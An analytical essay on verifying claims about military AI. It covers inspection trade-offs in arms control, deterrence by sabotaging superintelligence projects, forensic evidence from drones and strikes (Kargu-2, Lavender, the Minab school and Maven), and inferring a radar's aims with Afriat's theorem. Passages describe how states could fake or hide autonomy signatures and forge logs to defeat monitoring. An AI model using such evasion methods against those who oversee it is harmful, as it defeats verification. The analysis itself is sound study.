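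An assessor should treat a state's refusal to disclose information as weak evidence of cheating. The state may be violating the agreement, but it may also be protecting a valuable secret unrelated to the agreement, or hiding that its forces are weaker than others believe. The last possibility is especially important for military AI, because a system's reputation can rest largely on claims that no outsider has tested.

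States can also reveal less by asking for less inspection. In the early 1980s the United States proposed that inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty could visit missile-related sites at any time, then concluded that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its factories on those terms. It later proposed intrusive inspection of a single production facility, with a sensor that would identify a banned missile as it left without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. American officials understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. Soviet leaders decided that their generals were resisting inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military power.

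That last detail fits poorly with Coe and Vaynman's theory, which holds that domestic politics obstructs arms control only because inspections are usually dangerous. In this case, an institution had exaggerated the danger for its own reasons. The arms races in their cases account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries, but this does not establish how much of that arming the trade-off caused.

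### Drones, targeting software and data centres

The technology partly determines how much access an assessor needs and how much that access reveals. Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, describe this with two variables, which Daley (2026) applies to AI in *Proving the Negative*. One is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. If it is low, the assessor has to look more closely. The other is integration, or how many other military and economic activities use the same technology. If it is high, a close look reveals more.

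Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because the same enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But nuclear technology is separate from most other military activity, so inspectors at the plant learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft, which helps explain why many governments let them in. In the 1970s, satellites became widely used, and civilian and military ones became hard to tell apart. The superpowers then repeatedly failed to agree to ban anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle, since a craft that can dock with a satellite can sabotage it as well as repair it. The American government refused, and it considered the inspections that might have settled such questions too revealing.

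Small drones have much in common with satellites. A workshop can arm a commercial model within hours, and the same factories may supply farmers, film crews and armies. Large combat drones are easier to tell from civilian aircraft, but an inspector examining one would still see sensors and radio links that the air force uses elsewhere. Targeting software is harder to tell from civilian products, and inspecting it could expose more about other military systems. A program that finds lorries in aerial photographs could serve a haulage company or an artillery unit, depending on what its owner connects to it. In military use it may draw on drones, satellites and intelligence reports, so inspectors who traced its inputs would learn something about all of them.

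Daley puts data centres somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. The buildings, power supplies and cooling equipment are large and visible, but the same chips may serve a commercial laboratory and an intelligence agency on the same day. Inspectors who measured a training run closely could learn how fast a state can mobilise its computing and where the bottlenecks are.

These positions can change. In the early 1960s Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos while the space rockets were still on open pads, so American analysts could tell them apart. A government could do something similar by training its military models only in separate, declared buildings. Its military and civilian projects could no longer conveniently share chips, but inspectors in its civilian data centres would come across fewer military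 secrets. If a limit on computing is worded to cover every training run, civilian or military, the assessor no longer has to distinguish between them, although a visit exposes just as much.

### Does better monitoring make agreement easier?

An invented example shows how the two limits interact. Let a be the access that the inspected state grants, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The assessor's expected loss from undetected cheating is 20(1 − a), which falls as access grows. The inspected state's loss from exposure is 15a², which starts small and rises faster as inspectors reach more sensitive material. Each side gains 10 from a deal, in arbitrary units, and accepts if its loss is at most 10.

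The assessor accepts if 20(1 − a) is at most 10, so the access level a must be at least 0.50. The inspected state accepts if 15a² is at most 10, so a can be at most about 0.82. Both sides accept any level in that range.

Suppose that better analysis software then triples the damage an assessor can do with what it sees, to 45a². The inspected state will now grant access of no more than 0.47, but the assessor still needs 0.50, so no deal is possible, even though neither government has become more hostile or less honest. The same software may also be better at detecting cheating. If it cuts the assessor's risk to 14(1 − a), the assessor needs access of only 0.29, and the two can agree on anything from 0.29 to 0.47, which is a narrower range than the original one.

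Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argues that stronger monitoring can make agreement harder. He imagines a treaty under which the United States and China declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing. Even brief reports of chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with satellite images and data on power consumption and hiring, they could indicate when its next model is due. The inspected state also has to consider what a rival's future software may extract from data stored today, so it restricts what it provides. The assessor becomes less certain and asks for more. Domestic opponents of the treaty then use the remaining doubt to demand a stricter standard, which requires still more access.

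In the example, if legislators insist that the assessor tolerate a loss of only 7, it again needs access of 0.50, and a deal is no longer possible even though the technology has not changed.

| Situation | Assessor needs at least | Inspected state grants at most | Deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 0.50 | 0.82 | Yes |
| Exposure cost triples | 0.50 | 0.47 | No |
| Exposure cost triples, assessor's risk falls to 14(1 − a) | 0.29 | 0.47 | Yes |
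| As above, but the assessor tolerates a loss of only 7 | 0.50 | 0.47 | No |

Coe and Vaynman are more optimistic about better sensors. They suspect that satellites and intercepted electronic communications explain why most arms control agreements date from the second half of the twentieth century. Their main evidence is that talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, while similar talks succeeded in SALT I, after satellites had improved. But Soviet missiles had also become easier to tell from space rockets by then, so better cameras may explain only part of the success.

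Either effect can outweigh the other. In the example, once the exposure cost has tripled, a deal becomes possible again if the assessor's risk falls by little more than 5 per cent, from 20(1 − a) to 18.9(1 − a). If the exposure cost rises tenfold, the risk has to fall by about a third. Different curves would give different figures, so the example cannot settle the dispute, but it shows that a rise in exposure does not by itself establish Daley's conclusion.

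The effect of better monitoring also depends on whether it needs the inspected state's cooperation. If better satellites reduced the risk to 10(1 − a), the assessor could accept a deal with no access, and the harm from inspections would be irrelevant. A rival can photograph a data centre from orbit with or without a treaty, so refusing to sign would not prevent that exposure. Daley's argument is therefore strongest for monitoring that does need cooperation, such as taking readings from the state's chips or examining its code. Satellite images reveal almost nothing about targeting software, so better monitoring is more likely to obstruct agreement on such software than on large data centres.

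Daley proposes designing monitoring so that the finding on compliance is technically separate from all other information, and so that the inspected state can check what inspectors collected and kept. Cryptography and special hardware may help, but he considers it unproven that they would withstand a hostile state. An independent inspectorate that reported only whether a state was complying would avoid the problem in principle. But after what the CIA did in Iraq, a state might reasonably doubt that such a body could protect the state's secrets.

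### Showing strength without giving it away

A state that wants to deter an opponent has a reason to reveal its capabilities, since a weapon deters only if the opponent believes in it. The title of *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) refers to the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine to retaliate automatically but has not yet told anyone. The machine would have worked just as well if everyone had known about it. Green and Long are more concerned with what they call clandestine capabilities, which may stop working once an opponent learns of them. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. After a spy ring told Moscow, the Americans needed years to recover even part of that ability.

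A government that keeps such a capability secret deters nobody with it. If it only announces the capability, the opponent may not believe it, and a demonstration may help the opponent find a countermeasure. Green and Long suggest that the choice should depend on how unique the capability is and how easily the opponent could counter it. According to East German intelligence, the United States developed a programme called Canopy Wing in the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military command. Secrecy was the obvious choice because the capability was unusual and the Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses it exploited. In 1983, by contrast, the United States published intercepted Soviet radio traffic to expose Moscow's lies about shooting down a Korean airliner. This was less risky because other sources could replace the intercepts and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist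 an expensive overhaul of their communications.

Green and Long's later study, *Conceal or Reveal?*, found a similar pattern in long peacetime rivalries. States are more likely to signal a secret capability if it can be duplicated and if the rival's ability to counter it is in doubt. A state can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, gives the example of a navy that proves it can hit ships from a certain distance but withholds the technical data on its missile. The United States apparently went further in the 1980s, when it let the Soviet Union know that American stealth aircraft were effective and fed the Soviets false information about the technology. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter the aircraft.

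### What is different about software

Software affects both of Green and Long's considerations. Countermeasures can be cheap and quick. They mention alleged American efforts to disable North Korean missiles before launch by cyber and electronic means, which would largely fail once North Korea found and repaired the flaws. A targeting network could lose much of its value just as fast if a new paint pattern deceived it. But its owner can replace it much faster than it could replace a fleet of submarines, so the decision depends largely on who adapts first. If a rival would need three months to develop and distribute a decoy, and the owner could retrain its network in three weeks, the owner would lose little by showing the present version. A state without the data or engineers to retrain has more reason to hide its network.

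Convincing an opponent that the software works is harder. A video of fifty drones attacking together may look the same whether software is coordinating them, pilots are steering them or they are following a rehearsed script. The owner also chooses the terrain and weather for the demonstration. Even visible hardware can mislead. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's remark that Soviet warships, with decks full of missiles and guns, looked more impressive than American ships whose better weapons were inside the hull. Observers of military AI can see less than Luttwak could, so presentation is likely to influence their judgment more.

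Bluffing is therefore easy, and it may be worthwhile even if it deters nobody. Mahnken points out in *Selective Disclosure* that a state may reveal a system so that its competitors spend money on defences against something they only partly understand. But an honest inspection would expose the bluff, as it would have exposed Britain's empty stores, so a government that has exaggerated its AI has a reason to reject verification even if it has no forbidden system.

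Secrecy can also make a system perform worse. Holmes warns that a weapon is likely to disappoint in action if it is kept so secret that its users never practise with it in realistic conditions. Developers of learned software would also lose the recordings from realistic use that they need to find and correct mistakes. Governments also do not control everything the public hears, and Chapman (2025) argues in *Are New Defense Companies Giving Away Sensitive Info Through Marketing?* that new arms firms may undermine deterrence by publicising too much.

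### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed extending deterrence to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Under their scheme, called mutual assured AI malfunction, a state that tried to dominate others through such a system would expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

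AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* summarises the reasoning. A state that built a superintelligence might keep control of it and use it to undermine its rivals' security, or might lose control and endanger everyone. Either way, rivals would have reason to intervene, for instance by cyberattack, and the threat alone could stop the project. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side strikes first because the other would retaliate. Fujimoto and Benz define arms control as requiring a diplomatic framework, yet they cite the scheme as a prominent example of arms control for military AI.

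The nuclear comparison is weakest on when to act. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack, or after warning of one. Under this proposal, a state has to act before the dangerous system exists, based on an estimate of what its rival is building and how close it is to finishing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* names this difficulty in its title. In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, the scheme resembles a deal without inspections in which the punishment is sabotage, so it can work only if each side's own intelligence is good enough. Their formula also shows that states need better intelligence when the prize is more valuable. If governments expect superintelligence to be decisive, they will be strongly tempted to build it secretly, and their rivals will need correspondingly better intelligence.

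A state can locate a large data centre much more easily than it can tell whether the training run inside is a bid for dominance or the next version of a commercial product. Daley notes that more efficient algorithms can produce a stronger model from the same amount of computing, and that a finished model can gain new abilities when it has more computing time to reason, with no new training run to detect. Deterrence fails if a state overlooks a dangerous project, but a state that mistakes an ordinary project for a dangerous one may start a needless conflict. The scheme would also do little about military AI in general, because a useful targeting program can be small enough to train on a modest number of chips.

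States could reduce these errors by opening their projects to one another, but a rival reassured by a list of sites, chips and power connections could also use it to choose what to attack. Coe and Vaynman identify the same problem in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases. Easy access to the bases could have given the United States targets for a later war.

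The threat may also be hard to communicate. If a government describes the flaw that would let it disable a rival's data centre, the rival will repair it, and if the government says only that it has a method, the rival may not believe it. A threat to hit the power supply with missiles would not depend on secrecy, but carrying it out would be an open act of war.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They think states are likely to threaten sabotage anyway, and that the task is to find "the right set of stabilizing measures". Their prediction of how rivals would behave is persuasive, but it does not show that the threats would keep the peace. Daley doubts that a leading state that expected a permanent advantage would accept monitoring,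 since early warning would help only its rivals. He also warns that detection is of little use once a state has trained a model and copied it. Attacking the data centre at that stage would destroy the equipment, but the state would still have the model.

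## Gathering evidence from outside

Journalists, human rights groups and states that rely on the threat of sabotage have no inspectors to send. They have to judge a military AI system by what it does in the open, what its owner buys and publishes, and what insiders disclose. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, argues that assessors of autonomous weapons should focus on evidence from combat and its aftermath. Nuclear inspectors can look for centrifuges, but building a simple autonomous weapon takes only basic programming skills, and hobbyists have built paintball turrets that find their own targets.

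### What each source can support

Satellite images are most useful for checking claims about computing. Analysts can estimate a data centre's power supply from its substations and cooling equipment, which limits the number of chips it can run. If each chip and its share of the cooling need 1.4 kilowatts, a 14-megawatt site can run at most 10,000 chips. The owner can evade the estimate by using buildings that nobody has identified, or inflate it by building halls and leaving them empty. Images can also refute a claim that a weapon stays within a certain area, if they show fresh craters outside it and the assessor can show that this weapon made them.

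Signals intelligence can help check a claim that a human decided on a given attack. A remotely controlled drone normally sends video to its operator and receives commands. Encryption hides the content, but a listener can still record when the link was active and how much data it carried. A burst of commands just before a strike suggests that a person was involved, although the owner could fake this pattern by sending meaningless data. Kallenborn adds that states may intercept orders or discussions about using lethal autonomy, which would help show whether AI controls a function, but a government that suspects eavesdropping can stage such a conversation.

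Contracts show what a buyer wanted a system to do. In July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected Bullfrog, which detects and tracks drones and automatically aims firearms at them. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) cites the purchase as a sign that autonomous weapons have reached the field. The purchase would refute a claim that the gun's aim isn't automated, but it doesn't establish whether a person or the system fires it. A state can disguise a contract by buying through a civilian agency.

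Test records can help outsiders assess claims about a system's limits. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) repeats Pentagon figures from 2024 for Maven, the American targeting aid. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Engineers may have improved the software since, and a system's owner can release only the favourable results. Genuine figures can also mislead. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions but reported 90 per cent confidence, so a spy who stole only the confidence ratings would have badly overestimated its accuracy.

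Doctrine, the official guidance on how forces fight, helps an assessor judge whether a claim is plausible. Kallenborn points out that an armed force has to fit any autonomous weapon into its training, organisation and facilities, so manuals and courses may show which functions it has automated. They may also define what counts as a human decision, but they cannot show that officers followed the rule on a particular day, and a false manual is easy to publish.

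Combat video can show that a system broke a limit its owner had stated, and sometimes whether a person had time to decide. The owner usually chooses the clips, and an editor can cut a few seconds or generate the whole scene. Footage from an interested party is still useful if independent evidence matches it. After a missile hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab on 28 February 2026, Iran's semi-official Mehr agency released a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking the naval base next door. The New York Times (2026) verified the video, which pointed to the United States because no other country in that war used Tomahawks. However, video of a missile in flight cannot show how its target was chosen.

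To learn whether a human made the decision, outsiders depend on leaks and interviews, which are often the best evidence but are easy to distort. An officer may blame the software to protect himself, a contractor may blame the officer, and an intelligence service can supply a false defector. The assessor needs to know whether the source saw the event and what the source stands to gain.

### Taking a captured drone apart

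Captured hardware gives an assessor the closest look at a weapon that is possible without the owner's consent. Ukraine and Russia have each built more than a million drones, according to Kallenborn, and they lose so many that investigators have plenty of wreckage. Investigators first identify and trace the components, as Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that documents weapons in war zones, has done. They then try to copy the drone's memory, which may hold flight logs, altitude data, images and video. Finally, they can reverse engineer the software, using the machine code to work out what the program does. They may have reference copies of a commercial drone's memory for comparison, but they have none for military drones, which may also encrypt their data or destroy themselves.

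A drone's hardware can offer evidence about its autonomy even when its software cannot be read. Kallenborn regards an apparent inability to receive remote input as strong evidence that a drone operates autonomously, and the absence of a specialised AI chip as strong evidence that it lacks autonomous capability. The presence of such a chip is weak evidence of autonomy, because it may only process video or guide the final approach to a target that a person chose.

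Both of his stronger inferences need qualifying. A drone without a receiver may be flying to coordinates that a person entered before launch, as many cruise missiles do. An ordinary processor can run a simple targeting program, as the Harpy and the paintball turrets suggest, so a missing AI chip is stronger evidence against advanced image recognition than against autonomy.

Captured hardware is most useful for checking whether AI could control a function and whether physical limits, such as fuel, match the owner's claims. An intact log could also show whether a person decided on an attack. However, the captor could alter the memory before showing it to anyone, and the owner could let a rival capture a drone with harmless software. Having neutral laboratories examine several drones from different battles would make either deception harder.

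### Speed, jamming and numbers

Kallenborn suggests that sensors could reveal autonomy by recording responses far quicker than a human's. A person takes roughly a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, and longer to recognise a target and decide what to do. Suppose a van emerges from behind a building and a drone overhead starts its dive a tenth of a second later. Nobody could have seen the van from that drone and reacted in time, but the operator may have been watching it through a second drone on the other side of the building and given the order early. Among several hundred attacks, a few will also look too fast for a human by coincidence. The assessor should therefore compare reaction times across all the attacks and check what other sensors were nearby.

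A legal minimum decision time would give observers a clearer threshold. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt, so a very fast shot at an incoming missile would not be a breach. A slower attack would not prove that a human had made the decision, since a programmer can make a machine wait six seconds.

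An attack that continues despite jamming suggests that the drone no longer needs its operator, but there are other explanations. Some drones can follow a target by machine vision once a person has selected it. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers nearly 280 metres in ten seconds, so the operator could have selected the target before the drone entered the jammed area. The jammer may also have covered the wrong frequencies, or the drone may be controlled through an optical fibre that it unreels behind it, as some drones on both sides in Ukraine are. The most useful evidence is what the drone hit. If it struck a lorry that drove out of a shed after the link failed, the operator could not have selected that lorry from the drone's video.

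Counting drones helps an assessor judge whether humans control them only if the assessor counts attacks that overlap. Suppose observers know of 12 operators, and each drone needs one operator's full attention for its last 20 seconds. Together the operators could guide 72 attacks in two minutes, but only 12 at once. Sixty strikes spread over two minutes would therefore be consistent with human control, but 30 drones making their final approach together would not, unless the observers had missed some operators, which could easily happen because operators can work from another city. The drones may also be following preprogrammed routes, a kind of autonomy that Kallenborn says has not particularly worried arms controllers. Such drones would miss vehicles that moved, so he regards many drones adapting to events as better evidence than large numbers alone.

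The number of strikes is poor evidence of whether armed forces are using AI targeting aids. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran. The Washington Post (2026), citing five people familiar with the matter, reported that American and Israeli forces were both using Maven, a targeting aid. The pace of the strikes alone could not have shown this, because many teams work in parallel and armed forces draw up target lists years ahead.

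An owner can also fake or suppress these signs, for example by delaying the machine's responses to make them look human, or by hiding extra pilots to make an ordinary drone fleet look autonomous. The deception is harder to keep up over many observations in varied conditions. Those observations also allow more formal inference.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2021 a United Nations panel monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported that forces fighting for the Tripoli government had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers the year before, using combat drones "or" autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition with four rotors. Readers cannot tell from this wording which of them struck anyone, but many news outlets presented the attacks as the first time an autonomous weapon had hunted people. The panel added that the autonomous weapons were programmed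 to be able to attack without a data link to the operator, but it published no flight log or recovered software to show that anyone had used this capability.

Kallenborn recounts that Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence industry agency, denied that the Kargu-2 had operated in this way but acknowledged that Turkish platforms can field the technology. It is still unknown whether any Kargu-2 in Libya chose its own target, or whether such an attack killed anyone. Under the characterisation that diplomats adopted in September 2026, the Kargu-2 could count as an autonomous weapon based on its capability alone. Establishing whether a person decided on the attacks would still require evidence from the battlefield.

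### Lavender and Gospel

Insiders have disclosed far more about two Israeli targeting systems used in Gaza. In November 2023 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described Gospel, which recommends buildings to attack, and in April 2024 he described Lavender, which rates people as suspected militants. Both articles appeared in *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner *Local Call*. For the second, six unnamed intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, and that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

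The Israeli military had itself advertised Gospel as a way to produce targets quickly. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, denied using AI to identify militants, and maintained that analysts had to examine each target independently. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The army may have required independent examination and officers under pressure may have ignored the rule, and whether a database that scores people counts as AI depends on the definition.

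Outsiders have not seen the software, the full list of recommendations or the review records, so they cannot check the error rate or establish how typical the 20-second reviews were. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which campaigns on these issues, argues that an operator who has to approve a thousand recommendations in a day is rubber-stamping them. That is a reasonable inference about one person, but outsiders cannot tell from the total number of targets how many people shared the work. The officers' testimony is stronger evidence than anything public about the Kargu-2, though all six spoke anonymously to the same journalist.

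### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been part of its grounds. Satellite images show that a wall separated the two between 2013 and 2016, and The New York Times also found a sports field painted on the asphalt and separate public entrances. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) draws on security-camera footage, official statements about the timing and an interview with a resident. Iranian counts of the dead range from just over 150 to 182, most of them children.

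Wan and colleagues, at Uppsala University, say the likely cause was a targeting failure in which Maven processed stale data that still classified the school as a military compound. "The algorithm did not know," they write. They rely on a much more cautious article in Military Times. Its main source, Ihor Matviyuk, runs a Ukrainian drone company and had no inside knowledge of the strike. He thought the main problem was how close the base was to the school, not the AI. The article also cites former military officials who blamed people for giving Maven old data.

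American investigators reached a similar preliminary view. According to people who spoke to The New York Times in March, officers at US Central Command, which ran the war, had created the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The agency's target code still labelled the building as military. The investigators considered whether AI models or other data-processing software were responsible, but officials thought human error was more likely. They did not yet know why nobody had checked the old data.

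The United States has been slow to publish anything more. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that a formal investigation would interview everyone from the planners to those who carried out the strike. The findings reached Central Command in April, but an official quoted by KEYT attributed the later delay to failures going back years that needed further examination. In May the head of Central Command told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been hit. On 23 October the inquiry was still unpublished and AI's role unresolved, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted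 Minab Strike* (2026).

A fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council reported in September that the school building was "the intended point of impact", according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). That conclusion rules out a stray missile. Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* says the mission found that the United States had been reckless and had acted on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there without adequately verifying it. Relying on an old label for a building is a different error from relying on a poorly verified report about a commander. Both may have occurred, but software could have played a different part in each.

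The most direct evidence about AI comes from Bloomberg's September account of the Pentagon investigation, based on information from officials involved in it. According to the summary in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The order for an overwhelming opening assault had left less time to finalise targets, and the Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection staff. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* adds that an analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. EconoTimes says Bloomberg also reported that Maven recommended the site as a target.

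Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. After the strike, it nevertheless built new tools to look for inconsistencies that human reviewers might miss. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that people keep the final authority over what to attack, but his description of the procedure doesn't show how closely anyone looked at this building.

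Even accounts of Maven's normal operation differ. Military Times reports that Anthropic's Claude, a large language model within Maven, ranks targets and drafts legal justifications, while The New York Times says Claude helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Neither account establishes what Claude did with the school.

The use of Maven in the campaign and the outdated military label are therefore well documented. Unnamed officials have alleged excessive reliance on Maven, but no published official finding supports the allegation. Nobody has produced evidence that software chose the school on its own, and the claim that officers would have caught the mistake without Maven is only an inference. A similar mistake happened without AI in 1999, when American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA used old maps and mistook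 it for a Yugoslav arms agency.

### Grading confidence

When evidence fits both human and machine control, an assessor can easily take it as confirming what they already suspected. The following procedure makes the judgement easier for others to check.

1. Divide the allegation into narrow claims, and write down the competing explanations for each.
2. Estimate how likely each piece of evidence would be if a machine had chosen the target, and how likely if a person had. Divide the first figure by the second. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence does not help.
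3. Combine evidence that has a common origin. Twenty articles repeating one Bloomberg report count once.
4. Reduce the ratio for anything an interested party could have forged.
5. Multiply the ratios and apply the result to both a sceptical and a suspicious starting estimate.

Confidence could be high if both final estimates are at least 90 per cent, moderate if both exceed 50 per cent, and low otherwise. Suppose the wreck of the drone that hit a lorry despite jamming contains an AI chip. Both the hit and the chip would be unsurprising if the drone was only following a target its operator had picked, so they count as one piece of evidence. The assessor might think this evidence 90 per cent likely if the machine selected the target and 60 per cent likely if a human did, a ratio of 1.5. The fact that the lorry appeared after the link failed is more useful. If the corresponding probabilities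 are 50 and 5 per cent, the ratio is 10.

A flight log showing that the drone locked on only after losing the link might have the same ratio of 10. But if there is a one-in-five chance that the captor would have forged such a log whatever the truth, the probabilities of seeing it become 60 and 24 per cent, and the ratio falls to 2.5. The table starts with a sceptic who thinks machine selection is 10 per cent likely and a suspicious assessor who thinks it is 50 per cent likely.

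| Evidence | Combined ratio | Sceptic | Suspicious assessor | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack under jamming, AI chip | 1.5 | 14% | 60% | Low |
| Also, lorry appeared after link failed | 15 | 63% | 94% | Moderate |
| Also, flight log from a trusted source | 150 | 94% | 99% | High |
| Same log, but possibly forged | 37.5 | 81% | 97% | Moderate |

These probabilities are judgements, so the assessor should publish them to let others substitute their own. A low grade means only that the evidence has not established that a machine was in control, not that a person was.

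The evidence on Minab justifies high confidence that an American missile hit the school and that the intelligence was out of date. It justifies moderate confidence at most that staff relied too much on Maven, and low confidence that Maven changed the outcome. The most useful additional evidence would be a record of what Maven displayed about the building, who saw it and what they did next. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) proposes secure attack records with a similar purpose for armed uncrewed vehicles.

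## Inferring a system's aims from its responses

Footage, wreckage and attack records show what a system did in conditions that somebody else chose. An observer who can change the conditions may learn more. Suppose a drone flies past a foreign radar twice, first on a straight course and then swerving, and records the radar's signal each time. The differences may indicate the goal of the radar's software, and therefore how it will behave next. Engineers call this inverse reinforcement learning because it works back from behaviour to a goal. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer defines a goal and a program learns by trial and error how to reach it.

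The main military example is cognitive radar, which adjusts its pulses, beam or timing to what it has detected. Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues borrowed a test from economics in *Identifying Cognitive Radars* (2020). Since Paul Samuelson in 1938, economists have tried to infer from people's purchases whether their preferences are consistent, and the same mathematics applies to a radar that has to divide limited effort.

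### Prices, effort and a budget

The probe, α, is a list of positive numbers that the observer can set. The response, β, is a list of the same length that describes how the radar spends its effort. In economic terms, α contains prices and β contains the quantities bought. Multiplying each price by the matching quantity and adding up the results gives the total cost, α·β, which must stay within a budget:

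α·β ≤ 1

The budget can be 1 because the units are arbitrary.

In one version, the radar divides its time among several drones that the observer controls. Each number in β is the share of time the beam spends on one drone, and a detector on that drone can estimate this share. Each number in α measures how precisely the radar can already predict the drone's movement. Swerving makes a drone harder to predict, which lowers its α and favours spending more of the radar's time on it. In another version, the radar follows a single drone and adjusts the shape of its pulses. There, α describes the drone's manoeuvres, β describes how accurately the radar measures each part of its motion, and the budget caps the signal-to-noise ratio.

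Every later step depends on an assumption about the radar's budget. The observer needs to know the budget's form, but not its size. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) describes a version of the method that handles several constraints at once, provided that the observer knows them. With a closed radar, the observer may not know whether the real constraint is power, heat or the need to stay hidden.

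### Afriat's theorem

A utility function, U, gives every possible response a score. A radar counts as optimising if some utility function scores each of its actual responses at least as high as any other response its resources would have allowed. The function must be increasing, meaning that more effort on one drone, with no less on the others, always raises the score.

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat showed how to test for this without guessing the function. The data fit some increasing utility function exactly when there are numbers u and positive numbers λ, one of each per observation, such that for every pair of observations s and t

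uₛ − uₜ − λₜ αₜ·(βₛ − βₜ) ≤ 0

Here uₜ is the score of response t, and λₜ is the rate at which a little more budget would have raised that score. The term αₜ·(βₛ − βₜ) is how much more budget response s would have used than response t, under the conditions of observation t. If s would have used less, this term is negative, and the inequality requires uₛ to be lower than uₜ, because the radar could have chosen s with budget to spare but chose t instead.

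The reason an optimising radar passes is easiest to see when U is smooth and concave, meaning that its graph never rises above its tangents, and the radar puts some effort on every drone. At the best feasible response, the slope of U must equal λₜαₜ, because otherwise moving effort from one drone to another would raise the score. Since U never rises above its tangent at that point, U(βₛ) ≤ U(βₜ) + λₜ αₜ·(βₛ − βₜ), which is Afriat's inequality. Conversely, an observer who has a solution to the inequalities can build a suitable utility function directly from it, using a formula given below.

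Suppose an observer flies two drones, A and B, past two different radars. Following B takes fewer resources than following A in the first observation, but more in the second.

| Observation | Prices (A, B) | Response of radar 1 | Response of radar 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0.5, 0.25) | (0, 4) | (2, 0) |
| Second | (0.25, 0.5) | (4, 0) | (0, 2) |

All four responses cost 1. Radar 1 put all its effort on the cheaper drone each time. Each of its two responses would have cost 2 at the other's prices, so neither was affordable when the radar chose the other, and they cannot conflict. Setting every u and every λ to 1 satisfies the inequalities, since 1 − 1 − 1 × (2 − 1) = −1.

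Radar 2 put all its effort on the dearer drone. When it responded with (2, 0), the alternative (0, 2) would have cost only 0.5, so (2, 0) must have the higher score. The second observation implies the opposite, because (2, 0) would then have cost 0.5. The inequalities become

u₂ − u₁ + 0.5λ₁ ≤ 0

u₁ − u₂ + 0.5λ₂ ≤ 0

Adding them gives 0.5(λ₁ + λ₂) ≤ 0, which is impossible if both λs are positive. No increasing utility function fits radar 2.

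Contradictions can also form a cycle, in which the data imply that one response beats a second, the second beats a third and the third beats the first. Checking for such cycles is equivalent to checking whether the inequalities have a solution. The hardest step in proving Afriat's theorem is showing that a solution always exists when the data contain no cycle. With 50 observations there are about 2,500 inequalities in 100 unknowns, which an ordinary computer can solve easily.

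### Rebuilding the aim and predicting the next response

Once the observer has suitable values of u and λ, this formula produces a utility function that fits:

U(β) = the smallest, over all observations t, of uₜ + λₜ αₜ·(β − βₜ)

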